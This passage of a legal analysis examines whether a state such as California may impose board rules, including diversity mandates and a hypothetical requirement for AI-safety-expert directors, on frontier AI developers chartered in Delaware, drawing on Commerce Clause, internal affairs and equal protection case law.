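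No board election could satisfy both states if the chartering state required straight voting and the headquarters state required cumulative voting. In a company with 100 shares and five board seats, for example, one shareholder might own 30 shares and oppose the owners of the other 70. Under straight voting, each share carries one vote for each seat, so the majority wins every seat by 70 to 30. Under cumulative voting, the minority shareholder has 150 votes (30 shares times five seats) and can put them all behind one candidate. The majority has 350 votes but would need more than 750 to give each of five candidates more than 150, so the minority shareholder wins a seat.

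Some courts nevertheless read *CTS* as a general ban. In *TLX Acquisition Corp. v. Telex Corp.* (1987), a federal court in Oklahoma held that the state could not apply its own version of the Indiana law to corporations chartered in other states, because the mere risk of inconsistent state laws was enough to bar it. Delaware's court reached the same conclusion about shareholder voting in *McDermott*.

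Rubenfeld, then an associate at Wachtell Lipton, a law firm known for defending companies against takeovers, thought these courts were wrong. His first objection was that the Court upheld a law because it created no risk of conflict, which doesn't mean that every law that creates such a risk is invalid. Nobody thinks, for example, that New York's contract law is unconstitutional because it differs from Ohio's.

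He also looked at how the Court had handled inconsistent state rules in earlier cases. In *Morgan v. Virginia* (1946), Virginia required bus companies to separate black and white passengers, while other states prohibited it, so passengers might have to change seats at the border. The Court struck down Virginia's law under the Commerce Clause because the subject needed a single national rule, which only Congress could make. It did not apply one state's law to buses everywhere, whereas a constitutional internal affairs doctrine would apply Delaware's law everywhere to the corporations Delaware charters.

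Rubenfeld is convincing about the precedents, but his argument works less well in practice. A bus company can apply Virginia's rule in Virginia and Maryland's in Maryland, whereas an election of directors must have one result for the whole company. He accepted that a single law must govern each corporation's votes, but thought choice-of-law rules should select it. In his view, a state could regulate shareholder voting in a corporation chartered elsewhere if the corporation's most substantial business and shareholder contacts were with that state. Large AI developers would often fail that test because their customers and investors are all over the country and abroad.

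### What the pork case changed

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) greatly weakened the argument that a state may not regulate beyond its borders. The case was a challenge to California's Proposition 12, which about 63% of participating voters approved in 2018. The law forbids the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs kept in cages too small to lie down, stand up or turn around in. The state imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The pork producers estimated that compliance would raise farm production costs by 9.2%.

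The producers conceded that Proposition 12 did not discriminate against out-of-state farmers, since it imposed the same burdens on California's. They argued instead for an "almost per se" rule, a nearly automatic ban on state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce in other states. All nine Justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, explained that the three precedents behind it all concerned states that had manipulated prices to protect local sellers or buyers. He added that many state laws, perhaps most, influence behavior elsewhere, as when a state's income tax leads a company to move.

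The producers had also cited *MITE* for their rule. Gorsuch replied in a footnote that only a plurality, fewer than five Justices, had condemned the Illinois law for regulating outside the state. He read that part of the opinion as addressing a law that directly regulated transactions in other states between people with no connection to Illinois. The footnote leaves some protection for those with no connection to the regulating state, but a company headquartered in California could hardly claim to have no connection to California.

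The Justices then split over Pike balancing. They disagreed about whether judges could weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral and health interests, and about whether the producers had alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce.

| Justices | Could a court weigh these costs and benefits? | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
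| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the case continue |

Six Justices thus thought judges could do the balancing, and five thought the burden was substantial, but only four thought both, so the producers lost. Justice Brett Kavanaugh correctly concluded in his own opinion that six Justices had kept Pike balancing. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, wrote separately to explain that she was not reworking the test, and Chief Justice John Roberts defended it in an opinion that three other Justices joined.

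Those six Justices also endorsed the binding part of *MITE*. Sotomayor cited it as a case in which the Court struck down a law that neither discriminated nor concerned transport. Roberts went further, relying on the *MITE* majority's finding that the Illinois law's "nationwide reach" was an obvious burden on commerce. A law is therefore no longer automatically invalid because it has effects outside the state, but a judge may still count those effects as part of the burden.

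Kavanaugh also suggested that the Full Faith and Credit Clause might restrict states more than the modern cases imply. The producers had claimed that Ohio law expressly permitted the farming methods that California was punishing, and he thought the clause might bar California from imposing conflicting rules on Ohio farmers. A Delaware corporation could make a similar argument about a board that Delaware's statute allows. But no other Justice joined his opinion, and he took no position on whether the argument would succeed.

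### Does *Ross* expose Delaware?

*Dormancy and Delaware*, a Harvard Law Review note of January 2026, argues that *Ross* threatens the internal affairs doctrine, even though the case was about pork and none of the Justices discussed the doctrine. The Supreme Court has never made the doctrine a constitutional rule, so Delaware has depended on the dormant Commerce Clause to keep other states from regulating its corporations' internal affairs. After *Ross*, the note contends, discrimination is the only claim that clearly remains under that clause. An outreach statute that treats every company with headquarters in the state alike does not discriminate, so it could well survive.

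The note's main example, which is close to the question of AI developers' boards, is a hypothetical California law requiring directors of companies headquartered in the state to have certain job qualifications or education. Such a law would affect many Delaware corporations, which by the note's count make up at least 40 of the 53 Fortune 500 companies based in California. It would avoid the equal protection problem that defeated California's board-diversity laws, and the note concludes that it would probably be constitutional.

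The note also claims that the Illinois law in *MITE* would survive a Commerce Clause challenge today. This is the weakest step in the argument because it assumes that a law is safe once a court finds no discrimination. Six Justices rejected that assumption in *Ross* and cited *MITE* itself as their example. Five Justices did agree in the main opinion that the *Pike* cases usually serve to uncover hidden protectionism, but they acknowledged in the same passage that the Court has not ruled out challenges to laws that do not discriminate.

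The note's claim about the results of Pike cases is better supported. It quotes the law professor Daniel Francis, who found that the Supreme Court had not used Pike balancing to strike down any statute since *CTS*. A challenger can still bring a Pike claim but has little reason to be confident of winning.

A defender of Delaware has two replies. The first is that *CTS* still stands. The Justices did not overrule it in *Ross* or discuss its reasoning about a single governing law, and federal judges who agree with the *Telex* court can keep applying *CTS*. This is a reason for lower courts to be cautious, but as noted above, the Court in *CTS* upheld a state's power over its own corporations and did not decide how far another state's power extends.

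The better reply is that a board rule binds a company everywhere. California regulated only pork sold in California. In a part of his opinion that three other Justices joined, Gorsuch pointed out that farmers could give all their pigs more space, separate the pigs meant for California, or stop selling there. A corporation cannot have one board for California and another for the other 49 states, so any directors California required would also vote on factories in Texas and contracts in Japan. Roberts and the three Justices who joined him objected to Proposition 12 partly because it would force changes on farmers who did not want to sell in California, and they would probably see a similar problem with a board rule.

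This difference is real but not decisive. A company can escape a rule based on headquarters by moving its headquarters, just as a farmer can give up the California market, though the move may cost far more. The direct expense of two extra directors is also tiny for a company the size of Alphabet. Gorsuch and three other Justices, including Sotomayor and Kagan, relied on an older case for the principle that the dormant Commerce Clause does not protect a firm's preferred structure or methods of operation. A state could argue that this principle covers the make-up of a board. If the Justices divided as they did in *Ross*, Sotomayor and Kagan would probably decide the case, because they accept both Pike balancing and the holding in *MITE* but ask for strong evidence of a burden.

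The choice of court may matter too. *Dormancy and Delaware* doubts that the Texas Supreme Court would strike down a Texas outreach statute for Delaware's benefit. This is plausible for shareholder suits that begin in state court. But a company can often challenge a statute on constitutional grounds directly in federal court, as MITE did on the day of its offer, and federal judges have no state legislature to defer to.

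### The Texas bills of 2025

In 2025, Texas legislators proposed two bills that, as first drafted, applied to companies headquartered in Texas or listed on the Texas Stock Exchange, even if another state had chartered them. According to *Dormancy and Delaware*, H.B. 4115 dealt with a company's right to refuse shareholder proposals. S.B. 2337 dealt with disclosures about proxy advice, the voting recommendations that specialist firms sell to shareholders. The legislators later amended the bills.

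The note treats both subjects as undoubtedly internal affairs. That seems right for shareholder proposals, which concern what owners may ask of their company. It is more doubtful for proxy advice, because the firms that sell it are outsiders, as the bidder was in *MITE*. A state could also describe its rule as ordinary regulation of a commercial service.

The bills show two ways a state could regulate a foreign corporation, based on where it lists its shares or where it has its headquarters, though neither bill set qualifications for directors. A rule based on listing looks more like a bargain, because a company accepts an exchange's conditions when it lists its shares there. Companies would have a stronger complaint about the burden of a rule based on headquarters, because they may have settled in the state decades before the legislature acted.

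Texas's motive could also count against it in court. The note describes the bills as a direct attempt to displace Delaware as the leader in American corporate law. Selling charters is an interstate business, and all nine Justices in *Ross* accepted that a state may not use its laws to protect local economic interests from outside competition. A challenger could argue that Texas was making Delaware charters less valuable to win the business for itself. A California board rule for AI safety would be less open to that objection if it also covered companies chartered in California, because the state would gain no obvious commercial advantage from it.

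## Why did courts strike down California's board-diversity laws?

California has gone further than Texas by setting requirements for who sits on the boards of companies chartered elsewhere. A 2018 law, Senate Bill 826 (SB 826), required women directors. A 2020 law, Assembly Bill 979 (AB 979), required directors from racial, ethnic and LGBT groups that the legislature considered underrepresented. Judges blocked both laws because they violated equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that government will not treat similar people differently without a good enough reason. The judges did not rule that only Delaware could regulate the boards of Delaware corporations. Only one of the lawsuits also relied on the internal affairs doctrine, and the judge dismissed that claim.

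### What the laws required

Both laws covered corporations that had shares listed on a major US stock exchange and their main executive offices in California, wherever they were chartered. The head office was the only connection to California that the laws required. Alphabet and Meta therefore had to comply, although both are Delaware corporations. OpenAI did not, because its shares were not listed. By contrast, Section 2115, California's older outreach statute, exempts listed companies.

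California's legislature expected a conflict with other states' laws and specified that its own should prevail. SB 826 applied the rule on women directors to foreign corporations "to the exclusion of the law of the jurisdiction" that had chartered them, and AB 979 had a matching section. New York's courts found no such clear directive in the statute at issue in *Ezrasons*.

SB 826 required one woman on each board by the end of 2019, and AB 979 required one director from an underrepresented community by the end of 2021. Both laws later required more of these directors on larger boards. The table follows the statutory texts in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Meland v. Weber* (2021) and the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Crest, et al. v. Padilla* (2022).

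| Directors on the board | Women required by the end of 2021 (SB 826) | Directors from underrepresented communities required by the end of 2022 (AB 979) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 to 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 or more | 3 | 3 |

Both laws classified directors by how they identified themselves. AB 979 counted anyone who identified as Black, Hispanic or Latino, Asian, Pacific Islander, Native American, Native Hawaiian or Alaska Native, or as gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender. Nothing in the definitions stopped one person from counting under both laws, and a company could comply by adding seats instead of replacing directors.

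California's secretary of state could fine a company $100,000 for a first violation, $300,000 for each later one, and $100,000 for failing to file information about its board. Each required seat that stayed unfilled all year was a separate violation, so a nine-member board with no women might have owed $700,000 for 2022 if officials treated the second and third missing seats as later violations.

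### Warnings before the law took effect

The Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021) quotes an analysis of SB 826 written for the State Assembly before the vote. The analysis warned that opponents would probably bring an equal protection challenge, that a quota-like system "may be difficult to defend", and that the bill might conflict with the internal affairs doctrine.

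Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill anyway in September 2018. In his signing message he admitted potential flaws that "may prove fatal to its ultimate implementation", but he thought recent events showed that many people were "not getting the message". Both quotations appear in Fitton, *Court Rules California's Corporate Gender Quota Lawsuit May Go Forward*, a column by the president of Judicial Watch, the conservative legal group that sued over both laws.

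Alex Padilla, then secretary of state, had warned Brown a few weeks before the signing that the fines were probably unenforceable. He wrote that any attempt by his office to collect one "would likely exceed its authority". The letter emerged only at trial, according to the Associated Press' *Judge: California's women on boards law is unconstitutional*. Betsy Bogart, an official from the same office, testified that it had never fined a company and did not intend to.

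### The trial over SB 826

Judicial Watch sued in August 2019 on behalf of three California taxpayers. State law lets taxpayers sue to stop illegal public spending, so the group didn't need to find a company that had paid a fine or a man who had lost a board seat. Judge Maureen Duffy-Lewis of the Los Angeles Superior Court tried the case without a jury and ruled against the state on May 13, 2022.

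The judge applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. Courts usually presume that a law is valid unless the challenger proves otherwise. Under strict scrutiny, the state has to prove that the law serves a compelling interest, is necessary to that interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The judge first had to find that SB 826 treated similar people differently. According to Milstead's *California Trial Court Strikes Down Women on Boards Law*, the judge reasoned that ordinary board selection does not distinguish between men and women, whereas SB 826 forced companies to consider sex.

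The state then had to show a compelling interest, and it offered two. It argued that women directors would improve corporate governance and so benefit the economy, workers, taxpayers and pensioners. The judge found that the state had neither measured these benefits nor proved that women directors cause them. Some witnesses had described women as "consensus builders" who take fewer risks with investments, and she rejected such stereotypes as a justification. She also doubted that the legislature's real aim was economic. According to Fortt, Vaseghi and Huber, in *California Gender Board Diversity Law Is Held Unconstitutional*, she concluded from the evidence that it had been equity or parity between the sexes.

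The state also argued that the law remedied discrimination against women. Courts accept this as a compelling interest only if the state can identify specific, intentional and unlawful discrimination. The text of SB 826 did not mention discrimination, and the state relied on statistics about how few directors were women. But its own expert witnesses attributed the gap to the small number of open seats, women's difficulties with networking, and boards' preference for chief executives and for people they already knew.

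The judge also ruled against the state on necessity and tailoring. Because the evidence linking women directors to better results was inconclusive, she did not accept that the state needed the law to improve the economy. The state had not shown that the legislature considered sex-neutral alternatives, such as extending anti-discrimination law to board selection. The legislature also had not limited how long the law would last. A remedy for discrimination should put actual victims in the position they would have held without it, and a "critical mass" of women on every board would not do that.

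The finding on discrimination is the most debatable part of the ruling. If directors recruit people they know, and most directors are men, women will be chosen less often even if nobody intends it. The judge classed this as a cause other than discrimination because her test required intent. Intent is very hard to prove when boards choose candidates in private.

### The ruling on AB 979

Judge Terry Green, of the same court, had struck down AB 979 six weeks earlier, on April 1, 2022, in a case brought by the same taxpayers. He held no trial because the two sides agreed on all the facts that mattered.

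The state argued that the challenge to AB 979 was premature because its officials had not fined anyone. Green rejected this argument because the officials were already enforcing the law by instructing companies to comply and preparing public reports on which ones had complied.

The state also suggested ways to comply without discriminating. For example, a board could choose candidates anonymously and repeat the process if too few came from the listed groups. Green saw this as an apparently neutral way to reach a predetermined result. Adding seats did not help either, because each new seat would be open only to people from those groups. He reasoned that equal protection belongs to individuals, so past discrimination against a group does not by itself settle how the state may treat a particular candidate.

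Green then considered whether the state had a compelling interest. Under California precedent, the state may use racial categories to remedy discrimination only in a specific setting, such as teacher hiring in one school district. "Corporate board selection" was too broad because it covered every industry and the whole country. Even the 600 or so companies subject to the law had little in common beyond a stock listing and a California head office.

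The judge also found the state's statistics inadequate. A study by the Latino Corporate Directors Association had identified the race and ethnicity of directors at California's listed companies. The state's experts compared those figures with the general population, although most people are not qualified to sit on a large company's board. For example, a group might make up 30% of residents but 10% of directors. That gap is evidence of discrimination by boards only if the group's share of qualified candidates is well above 10%, and nobody had tried to measure that share.

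Green was more sympathetic than Duffy-Lewis to the argument about personal networks, accepting that recruitment through them was a structural problem that could plausibly stem from past discrimination. But the state had shown no history of discrimination on California's boards, and he would not assume one. He also found it believable that diverse boards make better decisions, but he objected that if a general interest in healthy businesses could justify racial categories, there would be no limit to what a legislature could do with favorable economic data.

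The state's case was weakest on narrow tailoring, although the legislature had tried gentler measures. California once ran a registry of qualified women and minorities, which charged candidates $200 every two years and companies $500 for access. Only 28 corporations joined. In 2013 the legislature passed a resolution urging companies to diversify their boards. It then imposed a numerical mandate without trying the obvious intermediate step of making companies disclose their boards' demographics. It had even rejected a disclosure rule for insurers that the state's insurance commissioner requested. Green suggested that the state could also have changed the secretive process boards use to choose candidates, which the state blamed for the problem.

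He also had doubts about the list of groups. When he asked why the legislature had chosen these groups, the state answered that they had statistical gaps and that no other group had asked to be included. Yet 42% of the covered companies already had an Asian director, while only 16% had an African American one. A company could also fill all of its required seats from a single listed group, so the law did not guarantee any particular group a seat.

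### Sex and race in federal court

The two rulings rested on California's constitution, and the judges applied strict scrutiny in both. The US Constitution has a less demanding test for laws that classify people by sex.

| Basis of the classification | Test under the US Constitution | Test in the California rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Strict scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
| Sex | The law must be substantially related to an important government interest | Strict scrutiny |

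The central purpose of the Fourteenth Amendment, which contains the federal guarantee of equal protection, was to end official racial discrimination. The US Supreme Court therefore applies strict scrutiny to every racial classification, including those meant to help minorities. It accepts "inherent differences" between men and women, so it allows sex classifications somewhat more often. A state still needs an "exceedingly persuasive justification" and may not rely on stereotypes. SB 826 therefore had a better chance in federal court than in state court, though the testimony about women's supposed virtues would have been a weakness there too.

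Creighton Meland brought the main federal case against SB 826. He owned shares in OSI Systems, a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, and sued in November 2019, when all seven of its directors were men. The law required the company to have one woman on its board by the end of that year and three by the end of 2021. A district court dismissed the case because the law imposed duties on companies, not on their shareholders.

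The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed that decision on June 21, 2021. OSI's shareholders elect its directors, so the law could work only by changing how they voted. Shareholders who ignored it risked exposing the company to fines. The judges held that a law requiring or encouraging people to discriminate by sex injures them enough to let them sue, even if the discrimination is against someone else. They did not decide whether SB 826 was constitutional. The district court later refused Meland a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while his case continued.

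The Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment, a Texas nonprofit whose members included shareholders and men looking for board seats, challenged both laws in federal court in July 2021. On May 15, 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California decided the claims against AB 979 in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. Weber*. The state conceded that the law classified people by race but called its numbers a "flexible floor". Judge John Mendez found that the law was a racial quota because it reserved a fixed number of seats for certain groups. The Supreme Court had declared such quotas invalid on their face in 1978, so he did not examine the state's evidence under strict scrutiny.

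Mendez also held that AB 979 violated Section 1981, a federal civil rights statute that bars racial discrimination in contracts. The state asked him to remove the racial groups from the law and keep the requirement for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender directors. He refused because the remaining text would make little sense and the legislature would probably not have passed it on its own.

### The internal affairs claim

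The fourth count of the Alliance's complaint alleged that both laws violated the internal affairs doctrine. The Alliance argued that the chartering state had always governed the number, qualifications and election of directors, and that California had openly overridden other states' laws. Mendez dismissed this claim at a hearing on the state's motion to dismiss, but let the other claims against AB 979 go ahead. His 2023 order records the dismissal but gives no reason for it.

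One weakness in the complaint is that it credited "the Supreme Court" with a position the Delaware Supreme Court took in *McDermott*, that the US Constitution requires the doctrine except in the rarest situations. The Delaware court's view of the US Constitution does not bind a federal judge in California. This may be why the claim failed, but Mendez could also have had a narrower reason, such as doubt that shareholders and job candidates can sue to protect another state's authority. The dismissal is therefore weak evidence that California may regulate the boards of Delaware corporations, but it does show that a challenger cannot count on the doctrine to stop a board law at an early stage.

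Scholars disagree about whether SB 826 regulated internal affairs. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, argued that it did and that California could therefore apply it only to companies chartered in California. On his view, the law would not have covered most of the largest companies it targeted, which are chartered in Delaware. Fisch and Solomon read the internal affairs doctrine more narrowly, and their reading would exclude a law like SB 826 because it pursued a social goal. Manesh expects Delaware's courts to reject that reading.

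The trial gave some support to Fisch and Solomon's argument. The legislature had claimed in SB 826 that the law would benefit the economy, working women, taxpayers and shareholders. If its main purpose had been to raise shareholders' returns, the law would look like ordinary corporate governance even on the narrow reading. Duffy-Lewis's finding that the real goal was parity between the sexes makes it look more like social legislation. The same finding weakened the state's equal protection defense because it undercut the economic justification.

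The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Meland* suggests that SB 826 regulated internal affairs. If the law could work only by changing how shareholders voted, it regulated the election of directors, which is on the Restatement's list of internal affairs. The court also used Delaware law to decide whether Meland's claim belonged to him or to OSI, because Delaware had chartered the company.

Manesh and Grundfest have the better argument that SB 826 regulated corporations' internal affairs. The law set qualifications for directors, even though it had a public purpose, and the legislature wrote the exclusion clause because it expected a conflict with other states' corporate law. But that does not settle whether California may regulate those affairs, and none of these rulings held that the Constitution forbids a state from setting board rules for corporations chartered elsewhere.

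### What changed while the laws were in force

Before SB 826 took effect, women held 17% of board seats at California-based companies in the Russell 3000 index of large US companies. By September 2021 they held more than 30%, compared with 26% nationally. The Associated Press' *Trial to determine if requiring women board members is legal* cites these figures from 50/50 Women on Boards, an advocacy group.

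The increase in California was at least 13 percentage points, but the law did not necessarily cause all of it, because investors were also pressing companies to diversify. The group's figures as reported give no national starting point, so they do not show how much faster California moved than the rest of the country. In a separate report, the California Partners Project said women held 26.5% of public company board seats in the state in May 2021 and called the increase a direct result of SB 826. It said companies were adding women at nearly four times the earlier rate. The faster pace is better evidence of an effect than the share alone, though it still does not separate the law's effect from other pressures.

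Companies were much less diligent about filing reports, as the secretary of state's figures show:

- In March 2020, 282 of 625 covered companies, or 45%, reported that they had met the requirement of one woman director.
- The next year's report covered nearly 650 companies. Fewer than half reported compliance, and more than half did not file the required statement.
- The March 2022 report covered 716 companies. Half did not file, and 26% reported that they had the required number of women.

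These percentages understate compliance, because a company that didn't file may still have had enough women on its board. The requirement also rose at the end of 2021, so the 26% is not directly comparable with the earlier 45%. According to 50/50 Women on Boards, about 40% of California's largest companies still needed to add women in September 2021, which implies that around 60% already had enough. Many companies apparently appointed women even though the state never fined anyone. The chance of a fine, the public reports, the legal duty itself and investors may all have contributed.

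It is less clear whether the new directors improved their companies. The Alliance argued in its complaint that most of the studies the legislature had relied on for SB 826 did not control for a company's size or industry, and that several contained warnings that they had not established cause and effect. It cited two reviews of earlier research, by Pletzer and colleagues (2015) and by Post and Byron (2015), which found little or no overall link between women's presence on boards and financial performance. It also quoted the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, who wrote that share returns suffer when companies come under pressure to appoint directors for diversity reasons.

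The Alliance chose this evidence to win a lawsuit, and the two reviews predate SB 826, so they do not measure its effects. They still make it hard to defend a mandate by promising higher profits. They are much less relevant to fairness in board selection, which Duffy-Lewis believed was the legislature's real concern.

### Where the appeals stand

California's secretary of state, Shirley Weber, appealed both state rulings. Workforce Bulletin's *Another California Board Diversity Statute Struck Down in Court* (2022) quotes her defending SB 826 as a way to "make room for highly qualified women", not to remove men. The appeals led to temporary stays that briefly lifted the two injunctions.

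In late 2022, the California Court of Appeal denied the state's request to keep the SB 826 ruling on hold during the appeal and cancelled the temporary stay (*Crest v. Padilla*, 2022). It did the same for AB 979. Both injunctions therefore took effect again, as Cooley PubCo's *Crest v. Padilla* reported. The AB 979 injunction forbids the state to spend any money on carrying out the law, according to the National Law Review's *Court Of Appeal Declines To "Sit On" Board Diversity Judgment* (2022).

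These short orders addressed whether to suspend the judgments, not whether the laws were valid. No state or federal appeals court appears to have decided that question since. In August 2022, Arnold & Porter's *California Set to Challenge Two Decisions* described a federal challenge as on hold until the state appeals were over.

The rulings against both statutes come from trial judges, whose decisions do not bind other courts. AB 979 has lost in both state and federal court, and its racial categories would face strict scrutiny on any appeal. SB 826 is a closer case under federal law, because a state can defend a sex classification with an interest that is less than compelling. But a win under federal law would not revive SB 826, because the state-court injunction rests on California's constitution.

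## Could a state require safety-qualified directors at AI developers chartered elsewhere?

The judges who blocked California's two diversity laws objected to choosing directors by sex, race or sexual orientation. A law that chose them for their knowledge would avoid that objection, but it would still interfere with companies that hold charters from other states. Suppose California passes a statute with these terms:

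- It covers every large frontier developer with its main executive office in California, whichever state chartered the company, and it expressly overrides the chartering state's law.
- At least two directors must be independent of the company and have expertise in AI safety.
- The company pays a fine for each of the two seats it leaves empty for a year.

The statute could borrow its definition of a large frontier developer from *SB 53* (2025), California's existing law on frontier AI. That definition covers a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

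The company in this example has a Delaware charter and nine directors, none of whom qualifies. It can replace two of them with safety experts or add two by enlarging the board to eleven, but the experts will have only two votes either way.

The drafters would also have to specify which board the rule covers. A parent company could train its models in a subsidiary, and a subsidiary that is a limited liability company may not have a board. The rule would therefore have to apply to the company at the top of the group. At OpenAI, it is unclear which entity that is, because the nonprofit Foundation's board appoints the board of the business.

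Four of the seven developers listed earlier have their headquarters in California: OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta. Together they would need eight qualified directors. One person could not easily serve on two of their boards, because the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law, generally bars anyone from being a director of two competing corporations. The independence requirement would also rule out experts who work for the developer whose board seat is being filled.

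### Is this an internal affair?

Director qualifications are usually considered an internal affair of the corporation. Delaware's corporate statute lets a company's charter or bylaws set them, and the Restatement lists the election of directors among a corporation's internal affairs.

Fisch and Solomon's narrower reading of the internal affairs doctrine would exclude a statute requiring safety-qualified directors. Their reading suits this statute better than it suited SB 826, because California defended SB 826 partly as a way to improve companies' performance, whereas a safety rule mainly protects people outside the company.

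Manesh points out that when Delaware's courts call a subject external, they also accept that no state's corporate law can regulate it. They could hardly accept that about directors' qualifications. Delaware's supreme court later took a middle position in *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020). It conceded that shareholders' rights under federal securities law are not internal affairs, but placed them within the "outer bands" of what Delaware corporate law may regulate. California could argue that safety qualifications belong in the same area, and that both states may legislate there. This is a stretch, since who may sit on a board is much closer to the center of corporate law than investors' claims under a federal statute.

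California could also point out that, according to *Dormancy and Delaware*, the category of internal affairs has shrunk over time as other bodies of law came to protect employees and creditors. But those laws mostly govern how a company treats its workers and lenders, and do not address the choice of directors. A court would probably conclude that the statute regulates internal affairs, and would then have to decide whether California may do so.

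### What would each state's courts do?

If the company refused to pay, California could sue it in a California court. The judge would have to follow the legislature's express instruction to apply California law, so the company's main defense would be that the US Constitution forbids the statute.

The developer would prefer to litigate in Delaware, where Examen won by suing first against a private investor. But it couldn't sue California in Delaware's Court of Chancery, because the US Supreme Court held in *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019) that a state is immune from private suits in another state's courts unless it consents. The developer could instead sue the responsible officials in federal court, most likely in California, where the Ninth Circuit's precedents would apply.

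A Delaware judge would probably encounter the statute only in a dispute between the company's shareholders and its directors. A shareholder might ask the judge to invalidate the last board election because none of the nine winners had safety expertise. Under *McDermott* and *VantagePoint*, the judge would apply Delaware law alone and uphold the election.

The directors would have a harder time if a shareholder sued them for letting the company run up fines. The Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *In re Massey Energy Co.* (2011) that directors are disloyal to the corporation if they knowingly cause it to seek profit by violating the law. The developer's directors would have to argue that California's statute was unconstitutional, so they had no duty to obey it. Delaware's judges might well agree, given their view of the Constitution in *McDermott*, but the defense would be weak if a federal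 court had already upheld the statute.

### Why a fine is easier to defend

California could have chosen a harsher penalty and declared the election of a noncompliant board void. The nine directors would then hold office under Delaware law but not under California law. Neither a bank making a loan nor the parties to a merger could be sure that the directors' approval was binding, and the company could not solve this problem by paying money. The Supreme Court's warning in *CTS* about inconsistent regulation fits this situation closely.

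If California only imposes a fine, both states agree on who the directors are, and the board's decisions stay valid everywhere. Delaware law permits the company to elect two experts, so it can comply with both states' laws. If it refuses, California can collect the fine from the company's property there without help from a Delaware court.

A challenger would answer that the fine is in effect a voting rule. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about SB 826 in *Meland* supports this and helps show that the statute regulates internal affairs. But even on that reasoning, a fine burdens the company less than a void election would.

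At SB 826's rates, two empty seats might cost the company $400,000 a year in fines. That is about 0.0005% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale, so a company that disliked the rule could pay the fine instead of complying. A much larger fine would be more effective, but it would also strengthen the argument that California was dictating the result of the election.

### Would the statute survive the Commerce Clause?

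The statute treats companies the same wherever they are chartered, and after *Ross* its effects outside California are not enough to invalidate it. More recently, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, business groups challenged California's climate-disclosure laws, which apply to large companies that do business in the state, wherever they are based. The groups argued that California was regulating beyond its borders, but the trial court dismissed that claim early in the case, according to Skadden's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins California Corporate Climate Risk Disclosure Law* (2025). The dismissal is encouraging for California, but it is a trial judge's decision about laws that require companies to publish information and do not change who runs them.

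*Pike* balancing is the greater risk. Under *MITE*, California has no interest in a foreign corporation's internal affairs for their own sake, so it would have to rely on its legitimate local interest in residents' safety. The safety benefit is hard to demonstrate when the experts have only two votes. The burden also seems small, since only a few very rich companies would each have to find two qualified directors.

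The challenger's best argument is that other states would copy California. Manesh reports that legislatures in Massachusetts, Illinois and Washington considered similar bills after SB 826 passed. The headquarters test limits this danger because a company has only one main executive office. At most two states could set rules for its board, the one that chartered it and the one where it has its headquarters.

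Delaware law currently allows the two experts to serve, so the developer can obey both states. If Delaware's legislature prohibited Delaware corporations from applying another state's qualifications for directors, the developer could no longer obey both, and it could rely much more heavily on *CTS*. As Delaware law stands, California would probably win under the Commerce Clause, though the result would depend on how much weight the judges gave to the fact that a company can have only one board.

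### Why equal protection is not much of an obstacle

The statute would need only a rational basis, meaning a reasonable connection to a legitimate government purpose, because it classifies people by expertise rather than by a protected trait such as race or sex. Judges presume that such a law is valid. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that a challenger must refute every conceivable reason for the classification, and that the legislature needs no evidence to support its choice.

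This would spare California most of the difficulties it faced at the SB 826 trial, because the state would not have to prove that expert directors make AI developers safer. It would be enough that a legislator could reasonably expect someone who has tested models for dangerous capabilities to notice problems that other directors would miss. States license doctors and engineers on similar reasoning. The statute could also cover only the largest developers, because a legislature may begin with the companies that concern lawmakers most.

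The drafters could still lose this advantage by defining expertise carelessly. If they admitted only US citizens, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, as courts generally do when states treat noncitizens worse. If they required directors to believe that AI could cause human extinction, the state would be favoring a viewpoint, which raises First Amendment problems. They would do better to define expertise by work experience, such as five years evaluating models for dangerous capabilities. This would also give companies the fair notice that due process requires before a state fines them.

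### Could a developer escape by moving its headquarters?

A state could require this, but the statute depends on the location of the main executive office. A developer could therefore avoid it by moving its executives to Texas, while keeping its researchers in San Francisco and its charter in Delaware. Some founders would consider this. In 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX would move its headquarters from California to Texas in protest at a California law about transgender pupils. For most companies, though, finding two directors would be much cheaper and less disruptive than moving the head office.

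California could make the statute harder to avoid by applying it to any developer that does business in the state, as it did with the climate laws. SB 53 is broader because its definition of a developer does not mention headquarters. Under either approach, a developer that moved to Texas would still have to comply. But New York and Illinois could then claim the same power, and a single board might have to satisfy many states. That would make the objection about inconsistent rules a strong one, although it is weak against a headquarters test.

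A better test would cover developers with more than half of their research staff in California. Section 2115 already uses payroll as one part of its test for foreign corporations. At most one state can have over half of a company's researchers, so each board would still face at most two states' rules. A developer would have to move much of its research staff to escape the test.

### What state AI laws require now

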